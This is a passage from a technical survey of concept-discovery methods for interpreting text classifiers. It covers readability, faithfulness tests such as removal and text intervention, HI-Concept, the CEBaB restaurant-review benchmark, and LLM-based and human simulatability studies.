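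The feedback in ECO-Concept adds a different kind of assumption, that a language model should be able to interpret a concept. This targets readability more directly than sparsity does, but readability then depends on how closely the language model's judgement matches that of readers.

### When the unreadable concept may be correct

A concept may also be unreadable because the classifier relies on a pattern that people have no word for. In that case the unreadable concept is an accurate finding, whereas the explanations so far assume that a readable concept exists and the method misses it.

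Li and colleagues' results are compatible with this. On a small language model, their measures of readability and faithfulness correlated at only 0.0 to 0.3, so readable concepts were not much more influential than unreadable ones. Yeh and colleagues' third concept for film reviews was vague, but it also raised the classifier's score. But both results would also fit a method that mixes p and a, because a mixture of two influential ideas is influential too.

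ECO-Concept provides some evidence that a classifier can be accurate without relying on patterns people can't understand. It matched an ordinary RoBERTa classifier's accuracy using concepts that people understood better than those of the other methods. Still, a third of its film-review concepts had no identifiable meaning, and the ordinary classifier may reach the same accuracy in a different way.

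Sometimes a concept seems to lack a clear meaning only because the reader doesn't know the subject. One of the most coherent topics in Hoyle and colleagues' paper consists of "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae", and its meaning is obvious to anyone who studies fungi. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because early participants needed too much encyclopedic knowledge. The choice of texts also matters, since the same direction in BERT can seem to mean different things in different datasets.

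Three checks could help an analyst decide between these explanations. The first is to divide the same concept space differently, for example with another sparsity setting. If the new concepts are readable and equally complete, the original method had probably mixed ordinary ideas. The second is to repeat the discovery with other random seeds and methods, because a pattern that recurs in the same form is less likely to be an accident of one run. The third is to show people labelled examples and then test them on new ones. If they learn to predict which texts activate the concept, the concept follows a pattern people can grasp, even if nobody has a name for it.

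## Testing whether the classifier uses a discovered concept

A concept can be perfectly readable even if the classifier doesn't use it to make predictions. Researchers test for use in four main ways. They check whether the concept's score rises and falls with the output (correlation), whether the concept scores are enough to reproduce the output (sufficiency), and whether the output changes when they delete the concept from the activations (removal) or edit the text (intervention).

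### Four tests on one example

In this constructed example, people who complain about a film's plot often complain about its length too. 40% of reviews contain both complaints, 40% contain neither, 10% complain only about the plot and 10% only about the length. The activation has two dimensions. The first is 1 if the review complains about the plot and 0 otherwise, and the second is defined the same way for length. The classifier's negative score is the first dimension, so complaints about length don't affect it.

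A discovery method finds two concept vectors, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Each mixes complaints about plot with complaints about length, because the two usually occur together. An analyst names the first vector "plot" and the second "length", after the complaint each responds to more strongly.

| Test | "Plot" | "Length" |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the concept score with the negative score | 0.92 | 0.86 |
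| Labels predicted correctly from this concept alone, with one cut-off | 100% | 90% |
| Change in the negative score after removing the vector (review with both complaints) | −1.12 | −0.84 |
| Change in the negative score after deleting the complaint from the same review | −1 | 0 |

**Correlation** shows that a concept carries information about the classifier's output, but not that the classifier uses the concept. Kerrigan and colleagues' feature rankings and Shi and colleagues' naive Bayes check provide evidence of this kind. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Joty and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the weakness with ice cream and sunburn. Hot weather leads to more of both, but ice cream doesn't cause sunburn.

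A **sufficiency** test shows whether the concept scores alone are enough to reproduce the classifier's predictions. Completeness is one such measure. A concept that merely correlates with the one the classifier uses can pass, as "length" nearly does here. The risk is greater when the test trains a network to turn concept scores back into activations, because that network can learn to produce the activations for a plot complaint whenever the "length" score is high.

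Removal shows that the classifier responds to a direction in its activations. In the example, it responds to (0.6, 0.8) because part of that vector lies along the plot dimension. The result does not show that the classifier responds to complaints about length.

Removing a concept can also create activations that no real input produces. Taking "length" out of (1, 1) leaves (0.16, −0.12), and no real review has a negative entry. The later layers of a real network might react to such an activation in ways unrelated to the concept. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) warns that methods of this kind tend to produce implausible inputs or network states unless researchers control them carefully. Setting the concept's score to a value from another review, rather than to zero, usually keeps the activation closer to the normal range.

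**Intervention on the text** is the only test that separates the two concepts here. Deleting the complaint about length changes the activation to (1, 0) and leaves the score at 1. This tests the idea behind the name, not the vector itself, so it works only for concepts that someone can name. Edits also rarely change one thing alone, since deleting a complaint shortens the review and may soften its tone. Yeh and colleagues' phrase-appending test is a rough version of this intervention, because it adds text to a review without changing what the review already contains.

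A null result can also mislead. If the negative score were the larger of the two dimensions, the classifier would use both complaints, but deleting either one from a review that contains both would leave the score at 1.

### Li and colleagues' faithfulness measures

Li and colleagues turn removal into an optimisation problem. They look for the activation h′ that is closest to the original h and has a concept score of zero. If the score is v · h, the shortest route is straight along v, which gives

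h′ = h − [(v · h) / (v · v)] v.

Their alternative is a very small step in the direction that raises the concept score fastest, which gives the directional derivative that TCAV uses. After either change, they measure the effect on the output in one of four ways: the change in the training loss, the divergence between the old and new output probabilities, the change in the predicted class's score, or the change in the true class's score. They left out one of the eight combinations because it was too slow to compute.

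They tested the remaining seven measures on concepts from Pythia-70M, a small model that generates text. They rejected the measure that combined the small step with the training loss because it gave inconsistent results on different subsets of the data. The other six were consistent but agreed only moderately, with an average Kendall's τ of around 0.5. If there are no ties, two measures with this τ put about three in four pairs of concepts in the same order. A claim that one concept is more faithful than another may therefore depend on the measure used.

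Li and colleagues also compared three sources of concepts: TCAV scored highest on the representative measures they chose, followed by a sparse autoencoder and then single neurons. This ranking is weak evidence that hand-labelled concepts are more faithful in general, because the TCAV result comes from a single concept, harmful questions, while the other two are averages over 100 randomly chosen concepts, many of which will matter little.

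The definition of removal also puts rare concepts at a disadvantage, because removing a concept changes nothing where its score is already zero, and the measure averages over every token. A feature for written-out ratings could decide the label of every review that contains one and still have a low average because most reviews don't contain one. Pythia also predicts the next token, so the ranking might be different for a text classifier.

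### Training concepts to have an effect

Zhao and colleagues argue that existing discovery methods find concepts that merely correlate with the output. Their method, HI-Concept, keeps the basic design of Yeh and colleagues' method, including the network g that turns the concept scores s(x) back into an activation. They add one loss term for rebuilding the activation accurately and another, the causality loss, for the effect of removing a concept:

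L_cau = −Σ_i Σ_x |c(g(s(x) with s_i = 0)) − c(g(s(x)))|.

Minimising this loss makes the output change as much as possible when a concept's score is set to zero. The table gives results for BERT on AG News with ten concepts. Impact is the average change in the output after removing one concept, and the last column shows the average change in the share of labels recovered.

| Method | Labels recovered with all concepts | Impact | Change in labels recovered |
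|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 99.8% | 0.001 | 0.01 points |
| K-means | 86.8% | 0.028 | 7.2 points |
| ConceptSHAP | 93.5% | 0.025 | 4.4 points |
| HI-Concept without causality loss | 99.9% | 0.029 | 3.0 points |
| HI-Concept | 99.9% | 0.058 | 10.5 points |

A method can do well on sufficiency but poorly on removal. The ten concepts found by PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation, together recover almost every label, but removing any one of them has practically no effect on average. The causality loss doubled HI-Concept's impact without reducing the share of labels recovered. Zhao and colleagues write that HI-Concept had more impact than every baseline on all models, but in their own results for a small transformer trained from scratch on AG News, a variational autoencoder scored 0.049 and HI-Concept 0.045.

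The comparison favours HI-Concept because it trains on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Training adjusts g along with the concepts, so g can learn to exaggerate the effect of a missing concept. The requirement to recover the labels accurately constrains g only when all the concepts are present. In the terms of Kůr and colleagues, the impact describes the reconstructed classifier, not the original. Removing each vector from the original activations, without g, would be a fairer test.

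Maximising impact may also favour concepts that restate the class. Zhao and colleagues found that predictions usually changed most when the number of concepts was close to the number of classes. One of their example concepts, with the keywords "NBA", "football", "Yankees" and "sports", is easy to understand but adds little to the label Sports.

In a human study of HI-Concept, four annotators read 100 news articles with BERT's predictions and chose up to three words per article that they thought had caused the prediction. HI-Concept gave these words an average impact score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. However, the annotators could only guess what BERT had responded to, so the result shows that HI-Concept highlights words people find plausible as causes, but not that BERT relies on them.

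### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

CEBaB provides pairs of texts that differ in one respect, which the constructed example needed. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change what each said about food, service, ambience or noise while keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the overall rating drops from four stars to two. The full dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each aspect, and five gave each text an overall star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

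For a classifier f, the effect of changing one aspect of a review is

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review).

The next table gives the average effect, in stars, of changing an aspect from negative to positive, for the human ratings and for a BERT classifier trained to predict them.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
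| Ambience | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real effects. The effects do have the same order in BERT as in people, but service and ambience affect BERT more strongly. One possible reason is that restaurants with good service often have good food too, so BERT may have learned to treat praise for one as a sign of the other.

To evaluate an explanation method, they compared the actual effect for each pair with the effect the method predicted, and averaged the error. They reported the error in direction, in size, and in both together. They tested six methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, against a simple baseline that doesn't analyse activations. To estimate how the prediction would change if the food in a review were bad, the baseline finds a different review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference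 between the two predictions.

The baseline had the lowest error overall. Only two other methods matched the best result on any measure. One was INLP, which tied for best on the direction measure. INLP removes a concept thoroughly by repeatedly training linear classifiers to detect it and projecting out the directions they use.

These results are a serious warning about TCAV and ConceptSHAP, although the comparison was uneven because only the baseline had information about which change to estimate. Given a review that praises the food, TCAV returns the same estimate whether the edit turns the praise into criticism or just deletes it, so it can't be right about both. The edits are also larger than the lobster example suggests. On a scale where 0 means no change, the amount of rewriting peaks at about 0.28 and again at about 0.77, so many reviews changed in more than a few words.

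CEBaB's main limitation for concept discovery is that people chose its four aspects in advance. Abraham and colleagues adapted ConceptSHAP to estimate effects for this fixed list, so the benchmark does not test ConceptSHAP's ability to find concepts. If a discovery method found that the classifier relied on ratings written out in the text, CEBaB would have no edited pairs to confirm it.

The pairs could still help to check discovered concepts that resemble one of the aspects. The score of a concept named "bad service" should change when an editor changes what a review says about the service, and stay roughly constant when an editor changes what it says about the food. An analyst could then take the edited review's activation, restore only the concept's original score, and see whether the original prediction returns. Together, these checks would test whether the name fits the vector and whether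 the vector affects the prediction, using a score that a real review produced.

### Can a language model predict the classifier from its concepts?

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the classifier will do. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this in three phases, using language models as the observers because a large comparison with people would cost too much.

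1. **Introduction.** The observer reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class.
2. **Learning.** It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some versions, the concepts that mattered for each one.
3. **Evaluation.** It receives new texts and must predict the classifier's outputs without any explanation, since an explanation of a new text could reveal the label.

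The score is the share of new texts for which the observer's answer matches the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. The observer sees each concept as a list of the words that activate it most, or as a label that another language model proposed. Some versions replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so the observer must work out what each class means.

The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the observer, with four datasets of biographies, film reviews and tweets, and classifiers built on DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3. It covered 24,560 settings and cost about $7. Scores from different settings aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues treated each setting as a vote and ranked the methods by how many head-to-head contests they won. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind COCKATIEL, came first overall. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which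 finds directions and allows negative values, did better on several existing metrics, but its concepts were less useful to the observer. Readers of a paper that reports only those metrics could therefore choose the less helpful method.

### How the observer can get by without the explanation

In September 2026, some of the same researchers critiqued this approach in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They repeated the test with other observers and more datasets. They reproduced the broad ranking, with SVD again near the bottom, but found two ways an observer can score well without learning how the classifier works.

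One way for an observer to predict the classifier's labels is to do the classification task itself. Half of the test texts are ones the classifier gets wrong, so an observer that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, observers scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task description and class names, with no examples and no explanation. To reach 0.7, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts mislead both models. Explanations added only small gains for three of the four observers, and for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern was reversed.

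The quality of the concepts sometimes made no difference to the score. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sparse autoencoder linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while SVD gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

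Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but allows another. The researchers added a baseline in which each "concept" is just the name of the predicted class. It tells the observer that "Class_0" means "surgeon" and nothing else about the classifier, yet it beat every real method. A discovered concept that restates its class, such as COCKATIEL's "the worst movie", could help the observer in the same way. The original ranking may therefore partly reward methods for revealing the classes. The researchers recommend including this baseline, using several observers and testing on more of the classifier's errors, where knowing the true label doesn't help.

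### What people predicted from the concepts

Sun and colleagues ran a prediction test with people, using 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified the texts without an explanation. They then saw one method's explanation, predicted the model's output and rated their confidence.

| Explanation | Beer: accuracy | Beer: confidence | News: accuracy | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
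| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

All four methods improved people's accuracy, although ConceptSHAP barely did so on beer reviews. ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL is very small, at one answer on beer reviews and two on news, given that three people answered each question and each method's accuracy should therefore rest on 60 answers per dataset. On beer reviews, people were less confident with any of the explanations than with none. They were least confident with COCKATIEL, even though it helped them answer almost every question correctly.

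Participants probably did not learn how the classifiers make decisions. Unlike the observers in ConSim, they saw an explanation of the text they had to judge, including how much each concept contributed to each class. In ECO-Concept, these contributions add up exactly to the class scores, so anyone can find the label by comparing the totals. The concept names can also reveal the label. For one harsh beer review, ECO-Concept's main concepts included "Unpleasant taste", and ProtoTEx's included "Disappointment with beer".

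The accuracy figures fit this interpretation. Sun and colleagues chose texts on which every method's accuracy was between 80% and 90%. If this means agreement with the true labels, each model misclassified two to four of the 20 beer reviews, and a participant who always answered with the true label would have scored at most 90%. To reach 98.3%, participants also had to predict nearly all of ECO-Concept's mistakes. The explanations must therefore have conveyed the model's output, but showing participants the predicted label would have done so too.

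ConceptSHAP's low score suggests that the label was not always easy to read from the explanation. Its concepts may have been too unclear for people to use, or their contributions may have pointed to the wrong class. Every method may also have scored slightly higher because people always judged the text once before seeing the explanation.

Sun and colleagues gave participants the concepts, so participants only had to predict the label from them. In their INTERPRETO paper, Poché and colleagues describe this as the second of two predictions, the first being from the text to its concepts. Withholding the explanation of each new text, as ConSim does, would test the first prediction too. Participants could also predict the effect of an edit, such as which label the classifier would give if the reviewer had praised the beer's aroma. They couldn't get the answer from the original label, and running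 the classifier on the edited review would show whether they were right.
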